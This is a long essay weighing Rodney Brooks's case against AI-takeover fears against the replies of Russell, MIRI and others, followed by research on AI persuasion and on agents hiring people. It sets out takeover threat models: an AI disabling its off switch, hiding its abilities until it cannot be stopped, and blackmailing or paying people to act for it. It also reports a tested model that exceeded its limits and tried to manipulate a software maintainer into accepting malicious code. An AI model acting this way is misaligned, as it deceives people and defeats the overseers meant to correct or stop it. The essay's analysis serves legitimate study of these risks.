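Near the end of the essay Brooks said what a malevolent AI would need in order to succeed. As premises and conclusion, the argument runs:

1. A volitional AI that could successfully harm people on purpose would need a direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands or other tools that outdo people's, and an understanding of humans deep enough to outwit them.
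2. Each of these requires much harder innovations than landing an aircraft on a branch, and more computing power will not supply them by itself.
3. Landing on a branch took more than a century.
4. So a successfully malevolent AI will most likely take centuries, and worrying about it now is "an immense waste of time".

Brooks's argument covers only machines that intend harm. An AI could also take over while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with hurting anyone, and Brooks did not discuss capable machines that are indifferent to people.

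Some understanding of the world is surely necessary, since a plan made without it would fail at the first surprise. It is doubtful that this understanding must be "direct", a requirement that goes back to Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis of 1990, which he had admitted might prove false. People learn a lot about submarines, viruses and central banks just by reading. Brooks could answer that these are people who grew up handling objects, and in 2014 nobody could point to a machine that had learned to understand the world without such experience. In *Review of Flesh and Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2002) had proposed giving machines virtual bodies in virtual environments instead of physical ones, and complained that Brooks had not discussed the idea.

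The requirement for hands is the hardest to interpret because Brooks wrote "and/or other tools". If a tool is anything that has effects in the world, such as money, malicious software or a hired technician, an AI certainly needs tools but may not need dexterity. If he meant only robot hands and similar equipment, dexterity matters, but it is not obvious that an AI needs such equipment. In Munroe's nuclear scenario, computers supply false information and people turn the keys. Lanier, writing on Edge in the same week as Brooks, agreed that the physical side was the real danger, but his example needed hardly any dexterity. He imagined cheap 3-D-printed assassination drones and thought it would not matter whether terrorists, bored teenagers, an AI or a purely random process sent them out. He thought society should worry about controlling the drones. Such a drone has to fly and find its target,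 but not handle unfamiliar objects. Dexterity may matter more for holding on to power, when someone has to repair the machines, than for seizing it.

The requirement to understand people is the most convincing of the three in the case of a takeover, since people would resist and could try to switch the machines off. But outwitting someone does not always take a deep understanding of them. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with no understanding of him as a person. Chess has fixed rules and politics does not, so the example is only weak evidence about politics, but it shows that Brooks needed to say how deep the understanding must be and why.

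Even if all three requirements hold, they might not take centuries to meet. Brooks based that time scale on one comparison with aviation, and a few lines later he called the time scale of AI "a completely open question". He cited a study of past forecasts as evidence that everyone who predicts human-level AI is guessing, which should apply to his own forecast too. He thought AI might, with spectacular luck, reach the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

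The requirements may also be connected. In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks had thought perception, learning and cognition might each need a separate discovery, but he allowed that a single mathematical idea might unify them and "enable rapid progress". If so, a machine that came to understand the world might come to understand people at about the same time.

Breakdowns play almost no part in Brooks's argument. He made dexterity a requirement, but he did not argue that robots would fall over, wear out or get stuck before they could conquer anyone. The robots in his essay work well. The Roomba has triply redundant ways of detecting a drop in the floor and needs a person only to empty its bin. The only machine part about to fail is in the jet engine, and the AI warns of it. Anyone who cites the essay for the view that robots are too unreliable to take over has confused Brooks with Munroe. Different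 evidence would count against each of them. Sturdier motors and longer-lasting batteries would weaken Munroe's argument but barely affect Brooks's. A program without a body that understood the world and could outwit people would be a serious problem for Brooks, even if robots kept breaking down as Munroe described.

### Performance and competence

*Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), written for Edge's 2015 annual question about machines that think, gave a more general account of the mistake Brooks had described in November 2014. He argued that people see a machine perform a particular task and assume it has the wider competence that a person who did the same task would have. He thought they made this mistake because "think" and "intelligence" are what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, words that carry many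 different meanings.

Chess was his simpler example. By 2015 dozens of programs that ran on a laptop had higher ratings than any human had ever achieved. Such a program did not know that it was playing chess, or what playing is. It could not explain why one move was better than another, except that the move led to positions where the opponent had worse options. It could help a human player only as a sparring partner, and the human had to draw the lessons.

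His other example was a deep learning system that labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person would say the same, and five years earlier AI researchers would not have predicted that a program could do so well by 2014. But the program had no model of how a baby's body parts fit together. It could only give each pixel a probability of being part of the baby, with no rule that pixels at opposite edges of the picture could not both belong to the same baby. It might have learned to detect patches that looked like eyes and patches that looked like feet without learning where feet can be in relation to eyes. It could therefore label a jumbled collage of body parts as a baby, while a person would immediately see a collage. A robot also could not use the program to work out where to reach to pick the baby up, feed it or change its diaper.

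The example shows why demonstrations mislead people. In humans these abilities come together, so anyone who can name the baby in a photograph can also point to its feet and guess how to hold it. Observers assume the same of a machine, and they are often wrong. Moravec had complained about showcase demonstrations for a similar reason, but Brooks described the viewer's mistake more exactly.

The distinction between performance and competence is less effective as an argument against AI takeover. Kasparov lost to a machine that had no competence at chess in Brooks's sense. Similarly, a system that performed well enough at persuasion, computer intrusion and making money could harm people even if it did not really understand what money is. Brooks could reply that those tasks, unlike chess, are open-ended and that nothing can perform well at them for long without competence. This is plausible, but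 it is a prediction about how far performance can go without competence, and the distinction alone does not show whether it is correct.

Brooks acknowledged his uncertainty. Deep learning grew out of backpropagation, a then thirty-year-old method of adjusting the connections in a neural network, which many researchers had wrongly been sure had no future. Researchers were already trying to teach the new networks about spatial structure, and he did not know how long that would take or whether it would fail. Even so, he concluded that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded". He compared them to seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drive, much as Winfield had compared general intelligence to faster-than-light travel.

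### Earlier reasons for the same conclusion

Brooks had been telling people not to fear a robot takeover since at least 2000, but at first he gave quite different reasons. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) said it would never happen because there would not be any "us" for the robots to take over from. Thousands of people already had cochlear implants, which connect electronics directly to nerves, and surgeons had begun trials of retina chips. A colleague at his laboratory who had lost both legs walked on prototype robotic legs. Brooks expected people to keep merging with their machines and so stay ahead of any pure robot. In a passage of *Flesh and Machines* quoted in Stanford's *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*, he added genetic engineering to the argument and dismissed worry about "mere robots taking over from us".

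The merger argument depends on human enhancement keeping pace with AI, not on robots being clumsy or AI being distant. The evidence for such enhancement was weak. The implants Brooks described restored lost hearing, sight or movement, which is far less than people would need to keep up with a superintelligence.

In a 2002 Salon interview, *Flesh, robots and God*, he gave another reason. Engineers would build robots step by step over twenty to forty years, keep the features they liked, and put controls in any "uppity" ones. He compared a lone genius building a dangerous robot to somebody building a 747 in the backyard. Like Rus's plan to agree on when to start worrying, this argument assumes that trouble will be visible early and that the people in charge will act on it.

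Brooks (2000), in *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?*, argued that humans are machines made of organic molecules and that they want things, so it should be possible in principle to build other machines that want things too. The robots of the time were far from this. They could not tell a vacuum cleaner from an ironing board, and they had less dexterity than a one-year-old.

He often measured progress against children. By 2005, according to Spinney, in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, his goals were the dexterity of a six-year-old and a toddler's ability to recognise objects. Brooks (2008), in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, extended this to four abilities that any true AGI would need:

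- the object recognition of a two-year-old
- the language of a four-year-old
- the dexterity of a six-year-old, who can tie shoelaces and pick a playing card up from a table
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old, who knows that her mother will look for the chocolate where she left it, even though her brother has since taken it

Apart from language, these are close to the three requirements of 2014, except that a malevolent AI would have to do better than adults.

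Brooks's 2008 article gave a much shorter time scale, though. It appeared alongside pieces by Zorpette and Horgan (2008) in *The Singularity*, a special report on the idea that self-improving machines will suddenly transform the world. Brooks expected gradual change. He wrote that a machine with all four abilities "may take 10 years, or it may take 100", and he strongly suspected that truly intelligent machines would not arrive before 2030. He also saw no reason why humanoid robots with dexterous hands should not exist by the middle of the century. The 2008 and 2014 forecasts are not about quite the same thing, since a machine with a child's abilities need not be able to outwit adults. But in 2008 he also expected future AGIs to convey "emotions, intentions, and free will", so he was not putting volition off to a later century. In 2014 he did not explain why his estimate had grown from 10–100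 years to several hundred.

Brooks had sounded less reassuring in Errol Morris's 1997 documentary *Fast, Cheap & Out of Control*, where he said that humans might not be necessary in a world of intelligent machines. Afflictor's *Some People Remain Nervous About The Growing Role Of Robots* quotes his later answer to the BBC that nobody could expect him to stand by a remark from a long day of filming twenty years earlier.

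### Reception

The 2014 essay pleased journalists who already thought the alarm had gone too far. A writer for the technology site Motherboard called it an "internet suplex", after the wrestling throw, and thought Brooks was closer to the truth than Musk. But he accused both men of dodging dangers that already existed, above all military drones and job losses. He found it ironic that the reassurance came from the maker of Baxter, a robot that could replace low-paid workers.

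The trade site The Robot Report reprinted the opening of the essay the day after it ran Pratt's remarks about smartphones. Alongside it was a newer video in which Brooks said that AI systems did not have the intentionality "even of an insect", and that he wished they did. He made the insect comparison again in an interview with the writer Martin Ford, giving it as his reason for not fearing superintelligence anytime soon.

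On 18 November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence that Brooks had dismissed, replied to the Edge discussion he had joined. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), MIRI said that some of the participants had misunderstood the standard case for AI as an existential risk, and suggested that they had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book.

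## How safety advocates replied

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, wrote that reply four days after Lanier's piece appeared, and it does not mention Brooks. It responds to the physicist Lee Smolin, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine. Muehlhauser disputed Smolin's view that the alarm rested on Moore's law, and wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the field's most cited researchers did. In a then-recent survey, those researchers' median answers gave it a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Muehlhauser wanted safety research to start early because he expected it to take several decades and to be harder than managing climate change, and because only a handful of people were doing it.

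### Russell's contribution to Edge

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, was the first to answer Brooks directly, in a piece that appeared on Edge after Muehlhauser's post. Its title, "Of Myths and Moonshine", refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as moonshine the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the story to counter Brooks's timeline of centuries, but most of the piece is about what a capable machine would do, whenever it arrives.

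Russell agreed with the sceptics that many arguments for alarm were unconvincing, especially those that relied on Moore's law or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. He complained that the other contributors had answered those arguments and ignored better ones by Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He thought it enough to show convincingly that the chance of AI ending the world was more than infinitesimal, and did not claim to have proved that it would.

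His concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", with no need for consciousness or malice. AI researchers usually measure the quality of a decision by expected utility. The machine considers each action a open to it, works out how probable each outcome o would be, and adds up the scores of the outcomes, weighted by those probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The machine then takes the action with the highest total. Its designers supply the function U, which gives each outcome its score, and nothing in the calculation checks whether U covers everything they care about. Researchers were spending billions a year making machines better at this kind of choice, whatever U was, so Russell thought the danger came from the field's ordinary aim and did not require an evil genius.

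He saw two problems. U may fail to match human values, which are very difficult to specify. And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to continue existing and to acquire resources, because both help it do its task.

### What happens to a variable that the objective leaves out

Russell explained the first problem with a general observation about optimisation. When a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those remaining variables, they may hate the result. He compared this to the old stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which people get exactly what they ask for.

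For example, a program might divide 100 units of river water a day between wheat (w), cotton (c) and the river itself (r), where fish live. Each extra unit of water helps a crop, but by less than the one before, so the designers tell the program to maximise 10√w + 10√c. Because this objective leaves out r, water left in the river adds nothing to the score, while another unit on a field always adds a little. The highest-scoring plan therefore gives each crop 50 units and leaves the river dry.

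| What the program maximises | Pump limit | Wheat | Cotton | River | Crop value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops only | 80 units | 40 | 40 | 20 | 126.5 |
| Crops only | none | 50 | 50 | 0 | 141.4 |
| Crops, plus 5√r for the river | none | 44.4 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 133.3 |

The program kills every fish for a 12% gain in crop value over the first plan because its objective includes no term for the river. If the designers had added even a modest one, the program would have kept 11 units in the river and given up about 6% of the highest possible crop value. Whether 11 units are enough for the fish depends on the weight the designers chose, which is the difficulty Russell meant when he called human values hard to pin down.

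Russell was right to write "often" rather than "always", because a variable goes to an extreme when it competes with something in the objective, as the river competes with the fields for water. The pump house's paint doesn't compete with the fields, so the program has no reason to change it. But land, energy, money and raw materials are useful for many purposes, so a system with wide powers would compete with people for much of what they need.

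While the pumps could move only 80 units a day, 20 stayed in the river and nobody had reason to notice that the objective was wrong. Russell's argument does not refute the roboticists' point that weak machinery can protect people from a badly chosen goal in this way, but the protection lasts only until the machinery improves.

Joshua Bongard, a roboticist, agreed with Russell about where the danger lies. MIRI, Bensinger's institute, excerpted his answer to Edge's 2015 question in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, along with those of other computer scientists. Bongard wrote that the danger of thinking machines would depend on how much leeway people gave them in pursuing their goals. A machine told to pull broken widgets off a conveyor belt in the best way possible would be useful, he wrote, though it would probably destroy more jobs than it created. A machine told to survive,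 reproduce and improve in the best way possible would probably give humans very little time to react.

### Instrumental goals

A farmer who saw the river falling would switch off the program and correct its objective. Russell's second problem is the more serious one because people fix most faulty software this way. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning one sought because it helps with many other aims, and the water program cannot irrigate anything while it is off. If there is a one in ten chance that the farmer will switch it off before it starts, the expected crop value of its best plan falls from 141.4 to 127.3. A plan that also disables the switch will score higher unless disabling it reduces the crop value by more than the difference. Muehlhauser made the same argument with a machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It would do best by turning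 all available resources into computers and removing anyone who might interfere. It would also benefit from improving its own abilities and from preventing people from changing its goal, since a machine that no longer cares about pi will calculate fewer digits. That was his answer to Kelly, who had wondered what advantage an AI would get from making itself unalterable.

Muehlhauser gave the same answer to Pinker, who thought that fear of AI projected the psychology of an alpha male onto machines. Pinker had pointed out that being clever is not the same as wanting something. Muehlhauser agreed but argued that two machines with quite different final goals may still pursue the same things along the way, much as a charity and a casino both need money.

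The argument applies only to a system that represents its own off switch and has some way to affect it. A chess program does neither, however well it plays. Muehlhauser also put his conclusion more strongly than Russell did. He thought taking over the world would be a good idea for almost any goal a superhuman AI could have. That is doubtful for a goal that is easy to satisfy completely, such as making one cup of tea. He knew of this objection and referred readers to Bostrom's book for a reply.

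Thomas Dietterich, another computer scientist in MIRI's collection, wrote that to improve itself explosively, a system would have to run experiments, discover simplifying patterns, design new computing methods, and then give those designs autonomy and resources. He considered only the last step dangerous and thought limiting resources was a practical remedy, since engineers already do this with untested devices every day. He regarded the idea of a devious system talking people into giving it more resources as great science fiction. Such limits make sense in a laboratory but are harder to keep once a system is earning money, because its owners then have their own reasons to give it more.

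### Bensinger on Brooks and Searle

Unlike Muehlhauser and Russell, Rob Bensinger went through Brooks's essay in detail, in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (January 2015). He also answered a review of *Superintelligence* by John Searle, a philosopher who held that computers can never have minds. Bensinger thought Brooks had done an excellent job of dispelling myths about current AI, but objected that Brooks had rebutted a panic about evil robots, which was not what worried Bostrom, Russell or Hawking.

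Brooks had attributed the alarm to excitement over deep learning. Bensinger's first charge was that this confused AGI with narrow AI. He blamed the word "AI", which researchers use for robot vision and speech recognition as well as for AGI, so a warning about AGI can sound like a warning about their daily work. Bostrom's concern did not depend on being impressed by the latest narrow systems. He directed an Oxford institute that studied technology over centuries, and was unlikely to lose interest on learning that an important invention was fifty years away. Bensinger was reminded of people who answer a warning about climate change by remarking that it is snowing.

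His reply put MIRI in agreement with Munroe about the robots of 2012. He wrote that nobody was asking whether "a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots" could take over the world, and illustrated the point with one of Munroe's drawings, captioned "When robots attack!"

The charge is only partly fair to Brooks. He did not confuse narrow AI with AGI himself, and much of his essay stresses how far apart they are. He attributed the confusion to other people, which would have been wrong about Bostrom. But the essay, as Robohub republished it, never mentions Bostrom, and some of the people Brooks was answering may well have made that mistake.

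Bensinger's reply about malevolence was stronger. Brooks had dismissed worry about AI that would be "intentionally evil to us", and Searle had argued that a machine without consciousness cannot have real malice, so it will not rise up and kill anyone. Bensinger thought both seemed to have a film plot in mind, in which a machine becomes more and more like a human until it acquires pride or resentment and rebels. In Bostrom's story, which has no such turning point, programmers make AI steadily better at planning and at working out how the world behaves, because those abilities are worth money. They also set it to improve AI itself. Eventually it carries out plans in which people are either resources or competition, and it can harm them without hating them, as an invasive species does when it drives its competitors to extinction.

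Searle had denied that Deep Blue really played chess against Kasparov, because the machine was not conscious. Bensinger replied that this would not comfort someone trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight that Deep Blue was steering. That person would want to know which outcomes the machine tends to bring about, and how well it does so. Bensinger described Bostrom's superintelligence as something like Deep Blue, but with a mastery of physical objects in general instead of chess positions, and argued that Bostrom did not have to assume it was conscious any more than Kasparov had to with Deep Blue. Bensinger did allow that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan as well as people do, because nobody understood consciousness well enough to know whether it would.

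His real-world example was Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software fault led to millions of automated trading decisions. The algorithms caused the loss without malice, by efficiently doing something their programmers had never intended. Muehlhauser had already cited the case to Kelly, who had written that AIs had not yet made a decision their creators regretted.

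Bensinger specified that Bostrom's case has to assume that faulty code can have real consequences, that a general version of Deep Blue is possible, and that a mismatch between what people intended and what they wrote will not simply disable the machine. Knight Capital is good evidence for the first assumption, and it shows that faulty software can keep working very effectively at the wrong thing. It is not evidence that anyone can build a general Deep Blue. The trading software also did not try to keep itself running, so it illustrates Russell's first problem but not his second. Brooks had said little against the first assumption but doubted the second, at least for the next few centuries. Bensinger replied mainly that nobody could be so confident about dates.

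### Later versions

The Future of Life Institute replied with a short list of corrections, *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, which attributes three confusions, over consciousness, evil and robots, to newspaper stories about killer robots. Its example of a machine with a goal is a heat-seeking missile, which is dangerous to its target even if it has no sense of purpose. The institute also expresses sympathy for Brooks, whom it names as one of the robotics pioneers that tabloids had unfairly demonised.

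The missile example answers part of Brooks's point about volition. He had written that deep learning gives a machine no "wants" or overarching goals, though a missile can have a goal without wanting anything. But a Roomba has a goal in that sense too. The danger comes from combining a simple goal with a very wide choice of means, and a missile has hardly any choice.

Russell returned to the argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In an article drawn from the book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he blamed what he called the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, had said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell answered that self-preservation would arise as a subgoal of nearly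 any objective, because a destroyed machine achieves nothing. He thought switching off a superintelligence would be no easier than beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. He also defended Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, giving the example that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to visit addresses divisible by 17.

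### Brooks's answers

By this time Brooks had answered the argument about goals, and Russell called his objection the most explicit criticism of Bostrom's claim. Brooks held that any program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve a goal people had given it would also understand that it was causing them problems. This is a better argument than his 2014 remarks about evil. A dangerous machine must understand people well enough to outwit them, and a machine that can predict how people will try to stop it presumably knows that they object.

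Russell accepted most of Brooks's argument. He wrote that the machine may well know it is causing problems, but if its objective leaves out what people are upset about, those problems won't matter to it. The water program could predict the dead fish and the farmers' protests exactly without the prediction affecting its choice. Russell is right about machines that maximise a fixed objective. Brooks's argument is stronger for a machine that treats an instruction as evidence of what the speaker wants, because understanding people better would make that machine safer. Russell had proposed something similar in early 2015, when he suggested that a household robot could watch its owner make coffee and learn that the owner values coffee, without coming to want any itself. He thought domestic robots would need to learn human values long before anyone built a superintelligence. The Roomba illustrates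 this need because it cannot tell its owner from a chair leg.

Elsewhere Brooks mostly returned to timing. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) carries an excerpt from his 2017 essay on mistaken predictions. The excerpt lists AI with "values different from ours" among the fears of things that are not going to happen, so he was aware of the version of the argument that doesn't involve malice. In his essay on Fukushima, from the same year, he wrote that no AI system would have any internal understanding of benevolence or malevolence in the next few decades. He didn't object to research on the subject, but he objected to talk of regulating AI research to prevent imagined dangers, and thought people should worry about other people using technology for malevolent purposes. "The next few decades" is a much weaker assurance than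 the "few hundred years" of 2014, though he did not say that he had changed his mind.

Brooks was harsher about the people who had answered him. In *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), he described an institute in the East San Francisco Bay that worked on the mathematics of making AGI safe. He did not name it, but the description fits MIRI. He counted 93 publications and presentations since 2001, about what he would expect from one middling professor with students. Of these, 36 were predictions of when AGI would arrive, including all ten papers in archival journals. The other 57 were theoretical, and he found no sign that anyone had used them in a working system. He wrote that almost all AI researchers wanted human-level AI to be safe, but that most understood it was a long way off.

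Russell could still be right about objectives, since an institute can be right about a danger even if it publishes little of practical use. But Brooks's count weakens the case for starting early. Bensinger had argued that safety research needs a long head start, because AGI being 200 years away would be no consolation if safe AGI took 250. The count raises the question of whether people can do useful safety work on a machine that nobody knows how to build. Russell's work on learning what people want is a partial answer, because engineers could try it on ordinary robots.

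### The missing answer about hands

The replies seriously weakened Brooks's argument about intent by showing that an AI could take over without being malevolent, or volitional in any sense that involves feelings. But they did not refute his three requirements, that such an AI would have to understand the world, understand people, and have dexterous hands or other tools. Russell and Bensinger assumed both kinds of understanding, since they were discussing machines that already had great ability. Someone could accept everything they said about such machines and still agree with Brooks that building one will take centuries.

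They said even less about how machines would handle physical objects. Bensinger quoted Brooks at length but left out the sentence about dexterity. The general Deep Blue he imagined can already rearrange physical objects, an ability that roboticists had found very hard to build, and his imagined robotic knight works perfectly. Muehlhauser's pi machine turns all available resources into computers. This would require mining, refining and construction, but he did not explain what would do that work. He discussed the physical side only in a footnote, where he rejected Lanier's view that actuators matter more than the AI behind them. He compared it to the idea that humans rule the planet because of their actuators.

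Russell came closer on Edge, where he pictured a decision maker connected through the internet to billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure, which would give it plenty of actuators without robot hands. Only the Future of Life Institute addressed the matter outright. The institute says on its page that a misaligned superintelligence would need no robot body, "merely an internet connection", and that even if robots were physically impossible, a very intelligent and wealthy AI could pay or manipulate people into doing its work without their knowing. It adds that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the textbook, had doubted that sort of reasoning in his own 2015 answer to Edge. He had spent an hour thinking about the news from the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was pretty sure that a mind like his running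 a thousand times faster would not have found one either.

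## Can an AI do harm without reliable robots?

The Future of Life Institute thought an internet connection would be enough for an AI to do harm, but Jaron Lanier had argued nearly the opposite on Edge in 2014. He imagined cheap 3-D-printed assassination drones, which would be equally deadly whether teenagers made them or an AI took over the printers and sent them out. He wrote that "the part that causes the problem is the actuator", meaning the drone. He thought technologists talked about rogue AI partly to avoid the uncomfortable political problem of controlling such devices.

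Luke Muehlhauser's brief answer in MIRI's reply is that actuators are not why humans rule the planet. A chimpanzee has two good hands and much stronger arms than a person. People came to dominate because they could work out how to make spears, ships and vaccines, and how to organise thousands of strangers to use them.

Lanier is right that if teenagers and an AI had the same drones in the same numbers, the victims would not care who sent them, and a net or a jammer would work equally well against both. But the AI in his story has already gained control of the printers, which is the hard part, and he mentions this only in passing. The two attackers would also stop being equivalent after the first day, because teenagers get bored, quarrel and get arrested, while a system that plans well could choose important targets and change its methods when the police adapt.

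Muehlhauser's comparison also has a gap, because humans have always had hands. Dolphins are clever but have built nothing, probably in part because their flippers can't hold tools. Intelligence seems to need some way to act on the physical world before it can develop more ways to do so. An AI might be able to act through people and existing machines.

### Borrowed hands

In 2012, a reader of Randall Munroe's essay on the robot apocalypse accepted that robots can do only limited damage, but argued that the best thing for harming a human is another human. Farming depends on machinery to plough and irrigate, the reader argued, and cities depend on gas, electricity and petrol. If those stopped, people would soon be fighting one another for food. The reader thought money mattered most, because machines record how much everyone has and could set every balance to zero. Appel reprinted the comment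 in *Bugs In The Robot Revolution*.

The unreliable robots Munroe describes would not prevent any of this. Knight Capital lost $440 million to its own trading software, which shows that a program can do expensive damage without a robot. But the commenter was describing a catastrophe, which is easier to cause than a takeover. Banks keep backups, and a blackout that starts riots also shuts down the computers the AI runs on, unless they have their own power supply. To keep lasting control, an AI would need most of this infrastructure to go on working.

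Safety advocates had considered that problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, discussed it in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. His hypothetical AI starts with an internet connection but no body. It solves a scientific problem that people have failed to solve, orders what it needs from ordinary commercial suppliers, and gets at least one person to do the manual work through payment, blackmail or deception. That work produces crude, very small machines, which build better ones. The AI can then act physically through its own machines and no longer depends on the person who helped it.

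Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six abilities that would give a machine great power, none of which requires a body: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, breaking into computers, inventing technology and making money. In his scenario, programmers build an AI that can improve itself with their help. Once it becomes better than they are at AI design, it improves very quickly. When it can plan for the long term, it hides its abilities and behaves as its makers expect, while it gathers money, computing power and people willing to act for it. It keeps up the pretence until it is too strong for anyone to stop.

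Neither story needs robots at the start, which is enough to answer Munroe. But each ends with the AI controlling new technology that works extremely well, and a roboticist would ask how it got from a design to a working device. Atkeson's team found that a few unexpected millimetres of drill bit could disrupt a robot even after months of practice. An AI designing an entirely new kind of machine would presumably meet similar surprises, and would have to discover them through experiments carried out by a hired stranger. Yudkowsky and Bostrom would reply that a much better scientist needs fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many fewer.

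Yudkowsky gave his readers a reason not to rely too much on any one story. People tend to find a detailed account more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true in full. Winfield applied the same arithmetic to his "big ifs". Bostrom thought a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any a human author could write down. It is reasonable to expect this of a very clever opponent, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing which move will lose the game. But it makes the scenario hard to argue with, since finding a flaw in the plan doesn't count against the conclusion. It is more useful to look at the individual abilities, because some of them now exist in a weaker form and researchers have measured them.

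### Persuasion

The best evidence is about persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 text conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with a bot about a nonpolitical topic.

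The researchers looked for skilled human opponents. They held a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited back roughly the best tenth. They also recruited professional canvassers and 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

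| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters lost to the AI again, even though they had practised against it for two four-hour sessions and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI's average.

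Brooks had said that a malevolent AI would need to understand people deeply enough to outwit them. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI had special insight into its partners. It wrote more and faster, averaging 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. In Brooks's terms, the AI beat world champions through performance without much competence.

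In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI clearly had the larger effect.

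Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to about zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision to give four and a half months later. This fading matters a lot for an election, but less for an AI that needs somebody to act only once, because that person does not have to stay convinced.

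Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and knew, or soon found out, that somebody would be arguing with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested discreet persuasion. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

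So people can see the most effective technique and walk away from it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easy but getting their attention is hard. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter won over, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for a traditional campaign. That saving is useful to a political party, but it is hardly a new kind of power. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, raises the stronger objection that campaigns and intelligence agencies have all had access to this technology, and there is no evidence that it works outside studies.

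These are strong reasons to doubt that an AI could talk a whole country into handing over power. They apply less well to Bostrom's scenario, which needs the cooperation of relatively few people. Some of them, such as engineers who work with an AI all day, would already be giving it more than 14 minutes of attention. But helping a machine escape its owner's control is a much bigger step than giving 21 pence to a children's charity, and nobody has tested on a large scale whether an AI could persuade people to do it.

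The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident that summer, during the institute's own testing. A model that was supposed to solve a cyber security challenge went outside the limits of the exercise and, without the institute's authorisation, tried to manipulate the human maintainer of an open-source software project into accepting malicious code. A robot would not have helped it do this. One incident is little evidence of how often models behave this way or how well they do it. But it is a clear example of the instrumental reasoning that Russell and Muehlhauser had described, because the model treated a person who stood between it and the solution as part of the problem.

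### Hiring

Paying people is simpler than persuading them, and AI systems have begun to pay. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets software agents advertise jobs for people, book them and hold the payment until the work is finished. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that, by the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by that summer.

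The number of jobs is much less impressive. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected every job advertisement they could see on the site on 20 February, about two weeks after it opened, and found 303. People had posted about two thirds of them through the ordinary web page, and 99 had come through channels meant for software. People may have posted some or all of those 99 too, since they can also use software channels, but some accounts posted in bursts that looked automatic, including one that wanted an urgent delivery made. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no record of a worker taking the job, so the data contain very little proof that anyone did the work.

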